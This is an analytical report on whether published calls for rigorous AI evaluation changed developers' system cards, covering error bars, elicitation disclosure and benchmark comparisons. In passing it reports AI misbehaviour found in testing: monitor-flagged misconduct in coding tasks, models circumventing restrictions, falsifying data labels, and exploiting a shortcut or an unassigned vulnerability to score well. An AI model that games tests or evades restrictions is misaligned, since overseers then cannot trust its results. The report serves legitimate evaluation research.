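# Did calls for a science of evaluation change what frontier AI developers publish?

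## What researchers asked for and what would count as a change

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call much the same document a "model card", "model report" or "technical report". The form goes back to 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short standard sheet for describing any trained model. These documents have since grown, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 runs to nearly 200 pages, on topics including biological weapons, child safety, political bias and the mathematics olympiad.

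Most of those pages report evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. The highest-stakes evaluations are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A threshold is the capability level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

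OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and describes the encryption, monitoring and other protections OpenAI added in response. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and treats Opus 5 as if it had.

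The card is the only public evidence for many of these judgements. Anthropic ran most of Opus 5's evaluations itself before releasing the model. Some used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which ordinary customers never get. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult examples in its own users' traffic. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on the released model, but they cannot easily repeat any of these tests.

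Third-party evaluations, run by organisations other than the developer, are sometimes published in the developer's own system card. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR worked unpaid, with API access and some information from Anthropic. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic had the chance to review and edit, and approved the final wording before the summary was included in Anthropic's system card.

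The cards also contain mistakes. The Astra card, which OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, gave the wrong scores for the model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because OpenAI had misconfigured the test. OpenAI corrected the scores on 22 September and logged the correction at the top of the card.

### Four calls in fourteen months

The earliest of the main calls for better testing is Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*, a blog post of 22 January 2024. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator of AI models, so it was criticising its own field. Companies had begun to tie release decisions to test results, and a decision not to release a model could cost a company a lot of money. The company might fight that decision in court, and Apollo did not think existing tests would stand up to such a challenge.

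Earlier findings supported the call for a science of evaluation. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that subtle changes in prompt formatting could shift the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Anthropic had reported a shift of about five points from trivial changes such as relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) or adding a space.

Apollo's other example shows that the ranking of models can depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. In December 2023 Google used a new prompting method and reported that its Gemini Ultra had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. When each model answered every question 32 times and took the majority answer, GPT-4 came out ahead. Days later Microsoft introduced another prompting method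 and used it to edge past Gemini Ultra's record.

This is a nuisance when comparing products. It is much worse in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because the reassuring result is a low score, which can mean either that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough.

Apollo summarized its agenda as two questions: whether testers are measuring the right quantity, and how far anyone can trust the results. It compared the field to aviation, which it said took until about 1960 to reach safety standards backed by statistical analysis, and it judged that the testing of dangerous capabilities was near the start of a similar process. Apollo described its post as a call for action, not a solution. Seven weeks later, the Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal made a similar plea in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024). It opened with the Volkswagen cars that detected a laboratory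 emissions test, ran clean during the test, and then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

The second main call came from the UK government. Its AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in 2024, after about a year of testing models. Of the four calls, it is the most concrete on dangerous capabilities. The institute recommends that evaluators start from a specific route to harm, such as an inexperienced attacker seeking help with a cyberattack, and write the prompts that such a person would write. They should decide in advance which result would count as crossing a threshold, and compare the model with experts, non-experts or other leading models. The institute also recommends writing the plan, and even a draft of the report, before the model arrives, a practice known in medicine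 and psychology as preregistration.

The institute also asked companies to give outside testers a helpful-only model as well as the one the public will use, the ability to switch off safeguards, and access for fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrow task. Testers also need to see the developer's own results and have enough time, which the institute estimated at one to two weeks for a round of automated tests, from start to report, and several weeks for the deepest work with human experts. Even so, it said its own elicitation efforts fell far short of what a determined attacker could achieve.

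*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addressed the narrowest problem and went furthest towards solving it. Evan Miller, who works at Anthropic, observed that developers put the best score in bold without checking whether the lead could be luck. His remedy is the confidence interval, a range around a score showing how far it could move by chance alone. He illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins a mathematics test by 2.5 points, while Dreadnought wins a coding test by 3.1 and a multilingual mathematics test by 2.7. Once Miller calculates the margins of error, only Galleon's lead is too large to attribute to chance. Dreadnought's leads are less certain because the coding test has only 164 questions and the multilingual test repeats the same 250 questions in ten languages.

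Miller wants developers to print the number of questions and the standard error under each score. The standard error is the usual measure of this noise and is used to calculate the interval. He wants them to compare two models question by question instead of comparing their averages, and to sample a model's answers more than once when they vary. He also wants them to work out beforehand whether a test is big enough to be worth running. In his example, it takes about 1,000 questions to reliably detect a three-point gap. He found one developer, Meta, already reporting intervals in its 2024 Llama 3 report, although he judged some of them too narrow and others too wide.

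The last of the four, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, March 2025), is broader and less specific. It argued that benchmarks poorly predict how a system will behave once people use it. It cited Rauh and colleagues, who found that by December 2023 fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took any account of how people interact with the system. The paper said evaluators should choose measures relevant to real use, keep revising them as evidence comes in, and build institutions to do the work, as the United States did for food, drugs and cars.

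The researchers' best example of the measurement problem is misinformation. A tester can check from the output whether a model's statement is false, but it takes a study with people to learn whether they would believe it, and a study of the wider systems that carry it to learn whether it would spread. A single "misinformation score" based only on checking for false statements would leave out most of what the word means.

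Weidinger and colleagues also give a reason to think that calls like these could work. Filling in a form that has a space for test results requires someone to run the test. The 2019 model card template had a space for scores broken down by demographic group, and they credit the template with making such tests more common across machine learning. Mitchell, who led the 2019 proposal, is one of the paper's ten authors. Others work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, and Miller also worked at Anthropic when writing, so some of the people asking developers to change were the developers' own employees.

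### The older sciences of measurement

Within weeks of Apollo's post, the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter, praised the initiative but also objected, with comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel".

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, is the obvious candidate for an existing field to borrow from. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had proposed applying it to AI three months before Apollo wrote. In psychometrics, a construct is the ability or tendency that testers want to measure, as distinct from the score they get. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct. A long-division exam written in Latin, for example, has poor construct validity as a test of arithmetic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* also draws on education, where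 statisticians learned to compare pupils who sat different tests, and on the physical sciences, which standardised their instruments and units so that laboratories could compare results.

Nearly all of the statistical methods carry over to AI evaluation. Miller's method for grouped questions comes straight from the social sciences, and he presents it that way. Constructs are harder to carry over. Psychologists have spent decades on what "verbal reasoning" is, while AI researchers still argue about what "reasoning" means for a machine. Stanford AIMS Lab writes, "Without clear construct definitions, validity analysis has no target." *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues for using methods from cognitive science but also lists difficulties in applying them to general-purpose AI.

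In its post, Apollo does credit researchers on fairness and bias with years of earlier work, including model cards, and urges the field to borrow from other disciplines. The objection bears more on whether the calls caused a change than on what they asked for. Error bars have been in statistics textbooks for generations, so a developer could start reporting them without having read any of the four calls.

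### From calls to a checklist

The table restates the calls as eleven things a reader can look for in a system card. Some are adapted from a post in which AI Security Institute staff mostly described how they themselves work, and which they wrote was "not intended to provide robust recommendations". Holding developers to the same standard is a choice, though a natural one, since developers run most of the tests. Later checklists, such as STREAM, are more detailed.

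| Head | Recommendation | What to look for | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical reporting | Show uncertainty | A standard error or confidence interval beside each main score | Miller |
| Statistical reporting | Show the size of the test | The number of questions, and how often the model attempted each | Miller |
| Statistical reporting | Test the gaps between models | A check that a claimed lead is larger than chance would produce | Miller |
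| Elicitation disclosure | Describe the effort | The prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget behind a result | Apollo Research; AI Security Institute |
| Elicitation disclosure | Show sensitivity to method | Scores under more than one prompt or set-up | Apollo Research |
| Elicitation disclosure | Test without safeguards | Dangerous-capability results from a helpful-only model, with a label saying so | AI Security Institute |
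| Construct justification | Justify the measure | A named construct, and evidence that the score tracks it in real use | Apollo Research; Weidinger and colleagues |
| Construct justification | Fix the threshold beforehand | The result that would count as crossing it, chosen before the test | AI Security Institute |
| Construct justification | Give a baseline | Scores for people, or for other models, on the same tasks | AI Security Institute |
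| Third-party involvement | Give outsiders real access | Named testers, before release, with safeguards off and fine-tuning allowed | AI Security Institute |
| Third-party involvement | Give outsiders time and information | The length of the testing period, and which internal results the testers saw | AI Security Institute |

The table omits two large requests, prediction and the monitoring of models after release, because readers can't check them in a document that a company publishes on release day. Weidinger and colleagues consider monitoring essential. Apollo asked how well tests on current models forecast future ones, and a reader who replied to *We need a Science of Evals* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, thought the post gave this too little emphasis: "The guiding light of science is prediction." A developer could satisfy every row of the table without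 being able to forecast anything about its next model.

### Adopted, partly adopted, rhetorical

Each recommendation can earn one of three verdicts. Take the first row, on uncertainty, and some invented companies.

A practice is *adopted* if developers follow it routinely across their main results. For example, reporting intervals would count as adopted if every company in the comparison printed one beside each headline score and each dangerous-capability result, even if they occasionally omitted one in an appendix.

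A practice is *partly adopted* if developers follow it for only some results, or if only some developers follow it. For example, one company might give intervals for its tests of resistance to misuse but percentages alone for the coding scores in its launch announcement, while a rival gives no intervals at all.

*Rhetorical* means that developers endorse the idea but don't apply it when they report results. For example, a company might warn in its introduction that small differences between models may be noise, then bold the top score in a table where the top two scores are half a point apart and neither has a confidence interval.

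A change is a difference between what a developer published before the calls and what it published after them. A developer that neither endorses nor follows a recommendation has not changed, and neither has one that was already following it in 2023. The cause of a change is a separate question, because developers also face other pressures, including laws. Anthropic, for example, lists California's frontier AI act and the European Union's code of practice among the rules it has to satisfy.

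### The documents

The comparison rests on four developers, with documents from 2023 and 2026 for each.

| Developer | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 technical report, with its system card (March) | GPT-6 Astra system card (September) |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 model card | Claude Opus 5 system card (July); Claude Mythos 5.2 system card (November) |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 report (December) | Newest Gemini Pro model card, with its safety-framework report |
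| Meta | Llama 2 paper | Newest Muse Spark report |

In each pair, the document in the middle column came out before Apollo's post, the first of the four calls, and the document on the right came out after the paper by Weidinger and colleagues, the last of the four.

This report uses a second 2026 document from Anthropic, the Mythos 5.2 card, because Opus 5 was not the company's most capable model. Anthropic says that for models that do not push the frontier, it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, which compare people who have the AI's help with people who do not. The lack of a trial in the Opus 5 card is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has given up on trials. Mythos 5.2 is nearer the frontier, and its card matters mainly for METR's section on outside testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos and the public model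 Fable are the same underlying system, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model in the Opus line, followed in September.

The choice of companies makes the results look more positive. These four publish more about their tests than most developers do, and the comparison only includes companies that published something substantial in both years. The sample has no developer that released a strong model with just a page of benchmark scores, and including one would lower every verdict. "Adopted" here means only that these four companies adopted a practice.

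A 200-page card will contain more error bars than a 20-page one even if its writers are no more careful, so the fair measure is the share of main results that have error bars. Developers also move evidence between documents. Anthropic now puts its overall risk assessment in separate Risk Reports, which cover all its models at once, and Google has its safety-framework report. A reader who opened only the card could therefore think a developer was publishing less when it had only moved the material.

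Comparing two snapshots also misses what developers published in the years between them. Meta reported confidence intervals for Llama 3 in that period, some months before Miller published his advice on how to calculate them.

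## Statistical reporting in 2023 and 2026

Miller's advice assumes that test questions are a random draw from a much larger pool of questions the testers might have asked. The aim is to estimate how well the model would do on the whole pool. A different draw would have produced a different score, and the standard error estimates how much the score would vary from draw to draw.

### The formulas, with a 33-question example

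For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If testers repeatedly drew new sets of questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a private biology test with 33 questions. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 33), or about 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus about 14 points. System cards contain tests of about this size. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes one with 22 tasks and another with 41.

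If a rival scores 88%, it has answered about 29 questions correctly, compared with about 26 for the first model. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors. The resulting interval runs from the rival being 10 points worse to 26 points better. The rival may well be the stronger model, but this result doesn't establish that.

The simple formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary standard error to account for correlation between answers about the same passage. The term is zero if those answers are uncorrelated, and if they are perfectly correlated, each passage counts as a single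 question.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models' results on the reading test DROP, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only about a tenth. Miller judged some Llama 3 intervals too narrow because they lacked this correction, and others too wide because Meta had used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on tests that give partial credit.

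The third request is for repeated runs. A score depends partly on chance, both in which questions the testers drew and in which answers the model gave. Asking each question several times reduces only the chance variation in the answers. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller shows that two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

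Testers should therefore average the repeats into one score per question. Treating five answers to each of 33 questions as 165 separate questions would make the interval too narrow. Miller also warns against turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. Doing so makes the answers steadier, but in one of his examples it triples the variance that repeats can't remove.

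Comparing two models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them, because they tend to do badly on the same questions and much of the chance variation cancels out. The standard error of the gap becomes √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the eight-point gap in the 33-question example shrinks from about 18 points to 13, which is still too wide to show which model is better. This method requires both models' answers to every question, or at least the correlation. If developers published only standard errors, outsiders could still make the cruder comparison that ignores the correlation.

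Testers do the last calculation, the power calculation, before running the evaluation. The number of questions they need is (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d², where d is the smallest gap they want to detect and V is the variance of the question-by-question differences. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. To distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that scores 88%, with a correlation of 0.5, testers would need about 170 questions, five times as many as in the example.

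Miller's figure of 969 questions for a three-point gap needs two adjustments. He says pairing cuts the variance by a third, but with the correlation he assumes, the cut is half, which lowers the requirement to about 730. He also assumes no randomness in the model's answers. If the model answers each question once, with the amount of randomness he uses in a later example, the requirement rises to about 3,600. But he calculates that asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gap on a 198-question test from 13.2 points to 7.5.

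### What developers printed in 2023

In November 2024, Miller wrote that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests. This was true of the best-known results of 2023. In March, OpenAI's GPT-4 report gave the model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, as 67.0%, and in July Anthropic gave Claude 2's score as 71.2%, both without error bars. The gap is 4.2 points, or about seven problems, and its margin of error is about ten points, so the scores could not show which model was better at programming.

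In 2023, however, Meta had people compare Llama 2's answers with those of rival chatbots on about 4,000 prompts, and its paper stated that the 95% confidence intervals were between 1% and 2%. The same paper listed scores on standard benchmarks without intervals. Intervals seem to have become common first in evaluations judged by people. Miller credits Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, with popularizing them.

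The dangerous-capability sections of 2023 contained fewer numbers that could have been given confidence intervals. GPT-4's system card described biological and cyber risks largely in prose, based on what expert testers had been able to get the model to produce. By 2026 developers were comparing scores with numerical thresholds, so their continued omission of uncertainty estimates matters more than it did in 2023.

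### Headline scores in 2026

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has forty rows of scores and no confidence intervals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, it lists Astra at 96.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, a difference of between one and two questions. Astra's entry has the same format as GPT-4's in 2023.

Some leads are even smaller. On the main set of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scores 53.5%, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and Astra 53.3%. The whole benchmark has 150 tasks, so the gap between first and third is less than a third of one task. According to a note below the tables, each score is the model's highest at any effort level, a setting for how long it works on a problem. Picking the best of several noisy scores pushes the result up, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for that.

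Anthropic discloses more in its card for Claude Opus 5. The scores in its summary table are normally averages of five trials, and the text after the table gives the size of most tests, such as 113 tasks for the coding benchmark DeepSWE and 2,500 questions for Humanity's Last Exam. The table still has no confidence intervals, and Anthropic prints the best score in each row in bold, a practice Miller complained about. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, Fable 5's score of 56.5 is in bold because it beats Opus 5's 56.3, a difference of five questions in 2,500.

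On FrontierBench, a set of 74 science and engineering tasks, Opus 5 scored 44.4% at one effort setting and 43% at the maximum. In the card, Anthropic describes this difference as "within noise". That is surely right, since the gap is about one task, but Anthropic doesn't say how large the noise is. This matters more when comparing Opus 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.5% on the same set-up. If both models made five attempts at each task, and if difficulty and correlation were as in Miller's examples, the margin of error on that 6.9-point gap would be about nine points, so the lead could be luck. Anthropic could settle the question with the task-by-task results it has.

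Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic does nearly everything Miller asked for. It combines many benchmarks into one capability index and gives Opus 5 a score of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) based on 40 benchmarks. Its more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, scores 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic says that Opus 5's score is nominally the highest it has measured but "statistically indistinguishable" from that of Mythos 5.

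It also explains the method, which lets readers criticize the intervals. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and used the range containing 95% of the results. Any two samples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with fresh benchmarks. If the index were a simple average and the benchmarks were drawn without repeats, the spread would be about half what it should be. If Anthropic didn't correct for this, the real intervals are wider, which would strengthen its conclusion that the two models perform equally well but weaken its conclusion that Opus 5 is above the long-run trend.

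Intervals also appear in several of the card's charts, including those for chart reading and computer-aided design, and in the section on model welfare, where Anthropic asks whether the model seems to be doing well. The company evidently has the data and knows how to calculate intervals, but it doesn't include them in the table that most people will read.

| Results | Typical entry | Confidence interval | Number of questions | Number of runs | Test of differences |
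|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 benchmark table, 2023 | HumanEval, 67.0% | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 2 preference study, 2023 | Share of wins, ties and losses | Yes, 1% to 2% | Yes, about 4,000 prompts | Not applicable | No |
| Astra launch tables, 2026 | GPQA Diamond, 96.0% | No | Rarely | No | No |
| Astra biology tests, 2026 | Tacit knowledge, 63.33% | None in the text | Yes | Partly | No |
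| Opus 5 summary table, 2026 | SWE-bench Pro, 79.2 | No | Yes, for most tests, in later text | Yes, usually five | No |
| Opus 5 virology tasks, 2026 | 0.802 | None in the text | Yes, two long tasks | None in the text | No |

These rows are enough to show that confidence intervals have not been "adopted", as defined earlier, regardless of what Google and Meta publish in 2026. Reporting of the number of questions and the number of runs has progressed further, although Anthropic and OpenAI differ on both.

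### Scores close to a danger threshold

Confidence intervals matter most when a score lands near the line that triggers stronger safeguards. Several scores in the 2026 cards do.

OpenAI uses four biology tests to judge whether a model has reached its "High" threshold, the point at which it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It states the size of each test and the score that would cause concern. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra, scored 79.2%, half a question short. Miller's simple formula gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. OpenAI treats Sol as High in any case, so the half question did not affect its classification, but a reader who sees 79.2% next to 80% in a table may conclude that Sol passed by staying below the threshold.

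Astra itself scored below the threshold on only one of the four tests, which involves fixing errors in 108 published laboratory procedures. It scored 41.4%, or 45.4% when OpenAI counts refusals as successes, against a threshold of 54%. The simple formula gives the adjusted score an upper limit of almost 55%. The true interval would be somewhat narrower if OpenAI averaged several answers to each question, but the score is too close to the threshold to say confidently that Astra is below it.

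Another of the tests shows why clustering matters. OpenAI reports 156 questions, but experts wrote them in groups of three about 52 laboratory procedures. Astra's unadjusted score is 48.4%, against a threshold of 36.4%. If the 156 questions are independent, the margin is about eight points and Astra is clearly over the line. If the three questions in each group rise and fall together completely, the margin is nearly 14 points and the result is no longer clear. The truth is somewhere in between, and OpenAI could calculate it from its own data. (Counting refusals as successes takes Astra to 63.5%, which is clear of the threshold either way.)

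The thresholds are also uncertain, because they depend on which experts were tested. The 36.4% threshold is the 80th-percentile score among 12 expert biologists, and the 54% threshold comes from 19 experts. An interval around the model's score alone therefore understates the uncertainty about whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Some results are so far from the threshold that statistical uncertainty doesn't affect whether they cross it. On 322 virology questions, Astra scored 55.8%, against a threshold of 31%, with a margin of error of about five points.

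Anthropic considers a model's performance notable if it scores above 0.80 on long tasks that involve planning how to obtain and build a virus. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of the two tasks and 0.872 on the other. The text gives no interval for either score and describes the first as meeting the benchmark. As with Sol, the narrow margin had no practical effect, because Anthropic was already treating the model as able to help with known biological weapons.

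Each of those scores is also the highest from several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Anthropic was already reporting the best snapshot's score in November 2025, when it said in its card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had sampled each snapshot several times on tests where the model acts as an agent. Reporting the highest score is a sensible bias in a safety test because it makes a dangerous model harder to miss. However, this means 0.802 doesn't estimate what the released model would typically score, and a standard error calculated in the usual way would be a poor measure of its uncertainty. Publishing the scores of all the snapshots would be more informative.

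For a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic plots each of the model's eight attempts beside the results of human specialists, 57 of whom have taken the test. The plot shows how much the model's results vary between attempts, but not how it would do on a different design problem.

### Claims about differences and zeros

OpenAI gives 95% intervals for one set of safety results, the share of fixed "jailbreak" prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that a model refuses. In another section, it says that a decline in Astra's handling of hateful images is "not statistically significant", but the text names no test and gives no interval, so readers can't check the claim. This description plays down a bad result, while the text gives no significance check for OpenAI's favorable statement, in its section on difficult prompts, that Astra was on par with or better than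 its predecessor "across all safety evaluations".

For one of the card's main alignment results, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the matched design that Miller recommends. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI reports as 53% fewer flags. If the flags are independent of one another, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70% fewer, so the improvement is real by this measure but could be well above or below half.

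The same comparison for GPT-6 Sol gave 42 flags against 66, which OpenAI reports as 36% fewer. The interval runs from about 6% to 57% fewer, so this reduction, unlike the first, is only just distinguishable from no improvement. Readers can calculate this interval only because OpenAI published the counts.

Reporting the number of runs matters even more when the score is zero. When a model fails in none of n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. In its launch tables, OpenAI gives Astra 0.00% on an internal test of whether models circumvent restrictions, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 0.29%. If there were 1,000 runs, Astra's zero would be consistent with a true rate of 0.3%, which is no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The tables omit the number of runs. By contrast, OpenAI's system card includes Apollo Research's finding that Astra falsified no data labels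 in 20,000 control runs, so its true rate in that set-up is probably no higher than about 0.015%.

OpenAI warns in the system card that seeing no failures in a test doesn't prove that the model will behave well elsewhere. This problem is separate from the number of runs, because even a million clean runs of one scenario would provide little evidence about how the model behaves in a different one.

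### Do error bars matter if the test is bad?

Other problems often distort a score more than sampling error does, and the 2026 cards contain many examples. On the 60-question laboratory test, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 90% when it counted them as successes. That choice changed the score by 27 points, more than twice the margin of error, and moved it across the threshold.

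Other tests had stopped working. OpenAI retired one on protein binding after finding that some versions of the model had learned from a variable name containing "single_true" that each puzzle had exactly one right answer. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, but OpenAI thinks the result may be inflated because the model had seen old vulnerabilities in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different one it recalled. A narrow interval around 100% would have made this score look more trustworthy than it was.

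Anthropic no longer relies on its suite of tests for whether a model can do AI research, because Opus 5 beats the top human threshold on all but two of them. It bases its judgement that Opus 5 cannot replace its researchers mainly on its staff's experience of using the model, so more careful statistics on the old tests would not change that judgement.

Error bars measure the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of questions and answers. They don't show whether the questions measure the right ability (construct validity), so the objection is right on that point. Miller didn't claim otherwise, and he set aside the question of which tests are good.

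A test that measures the right thing can still be too small, and a saturated test still needs statistics. If every leading model scores between 93% and 96% on 198 questions, a confidence interval shows that the test can no longer rank them, and a power calculation shows whether adding questions would help. OpenAI makes a similar judgement about its medical benchmark, HealthBench, which it believes is close to a "noise ceiling". OpenAI didn't say how much noise there was, which makes the claim harder to judge.

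As the standard tests become less useful, developers also turn to harder and more realistic ones. These tend to be expensive, so they get fewer runs. For example, in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic assessed the model against the most serious biological threshold, which concerns entirely new weapons. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was weaker in this area and did not cross the threshold, partly because of an experiment in which each model had 24 hours to run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while an early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another.

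That is one run against two, and the two used different effort settings. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done the experiment at scale, and it also cites weaknesses in Opus 5's work on other tasks. The experiment may well test the relevant ability better than any multiple-choice exam, but with three runs, only an enormous difference between the models could rule out luck.

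## How developers disclose the way models were tested

A score depends on both the model and how it was tested. Irregular, a security firm, ran GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on ten simulated cyberattacks, and OpenAI published two of the results in the Astra card. Astra solved nine of the ten at least once, which matters if an attacker can keep trying. Its average success rate was 59%, which matters if the attacker gets only one chance.

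Besides the number of attempts, a score depends on the wording of the prompt and on safety training, which can make a model refuse questions it could answer. When a model works as an agent, its score also depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed its earlier work and kept the relevant parts available to it. The limit on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) can matter even more. In the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the highest limit.

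Developers have opposite incentives when they report scores in launch announcements and in dangerous-capability evaluations. In an announcement they want their own model to do well, so they have a strong reason to find the prompt that suits it and little reason to do the same for a rival. In a dangerous-capability evaluation they benefit from a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to stop trying early to raise it. Unequal prompting in announcements is easier to document, because outsiders can usually test the rival too.

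### The Gemini comparison of 2023

Google's *Gemini 1.0* report (2023) is the standard example. It listed Gemini Ultra's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as 90.04% in bold, against 87.29% for GPT-4. Google had both models write out their reasoning before answering, a method called "chain of thought", and sampled 32 such answers to each question. If enough of Gemini's 32 answers agreed, Gemini gave that answer. Otherwise, it gave its single most likely answer without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

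The same table also has scores from the standard method, in which the prompt contains five worked examples. There the order reverses.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 samples with the fallback (headline) | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini, by 2.75 points |
| 32 samples, no fallback (appendix) | 85.0% | 87.3% | GPT-4, by 2.3 points |
| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |

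The fallback explains the gaps in both directions. It added five points to Gemini's score and practically nothing to GPT-4's. MMLU has more than 10,000 questions, so gaps this large can't be due to chance in which questions were drawn. Google also announced that Gemini was the first model to beat the human experts' 89.8% on MMLU, which was true only with the fallback.

The comparison was arguably unfair because Google picked the method that worked best for its own model, and nobody at Google had the job of finding the method that worked best for GPT-4, which Microsoft did within days. Google could reply that it treated both models the same way and that anyone who wanted the most out of Gemini could use the same method. Google also disclosed all the figures, which made it possible for outsiders to object.

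In other cells of the table, the two models' scores came from different methods. Google listed the smaller Gemini Pro at 79.13% on MMLU, using eight samples, and GPT-3.5 at 70%, using five worked examples. With five examples each, Pro's lead shrinks from nine points to less than two. Outside researchers retested both models that month in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023). Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo, and chain of thought lowered scores somewhat.

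OpenAI and Anthropic, like Google, published comparisons that favored their own models. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) showed that OpenAI had announced GPT-4o with an MMLU score of 88.7% using chain of thought, beside other models' scores without it. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o got 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's year-old scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released better versions. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks that had scores for both. He didn't think this was necessarily deliberate, and he still rated Claude 3 slightly higher from his own use.

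The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has since listed applying prompting techniques "consistently across models being compared" as good practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Following this practice would have ruled out the cruder cases, GPT-4o's chain of thought and Gemini Pro's eight samples. It would not have ruled out the headline comparison for Gemini Ultra, because Google applied one technique to both models. The remedy in that case is to report results from more than one method and give the standard method equal prominence.

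### Seven tests side by side

In 2023, developers explained fairly well how they had obtained their benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the number of worked examples included in the prompt for every benchmark, from none for the coding problems to 25 for a school science test. OpenAI ran the benchmarks on the "base" model, before the training that turned it into an assistant, and ran the human exams on the assistant. It scored each exam with and without the questions that GPT-4 had seen in training, and reported the lower score. Meta released the weights of Llama 2, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware could rerun the benchmarks on the same model Meta had tested.

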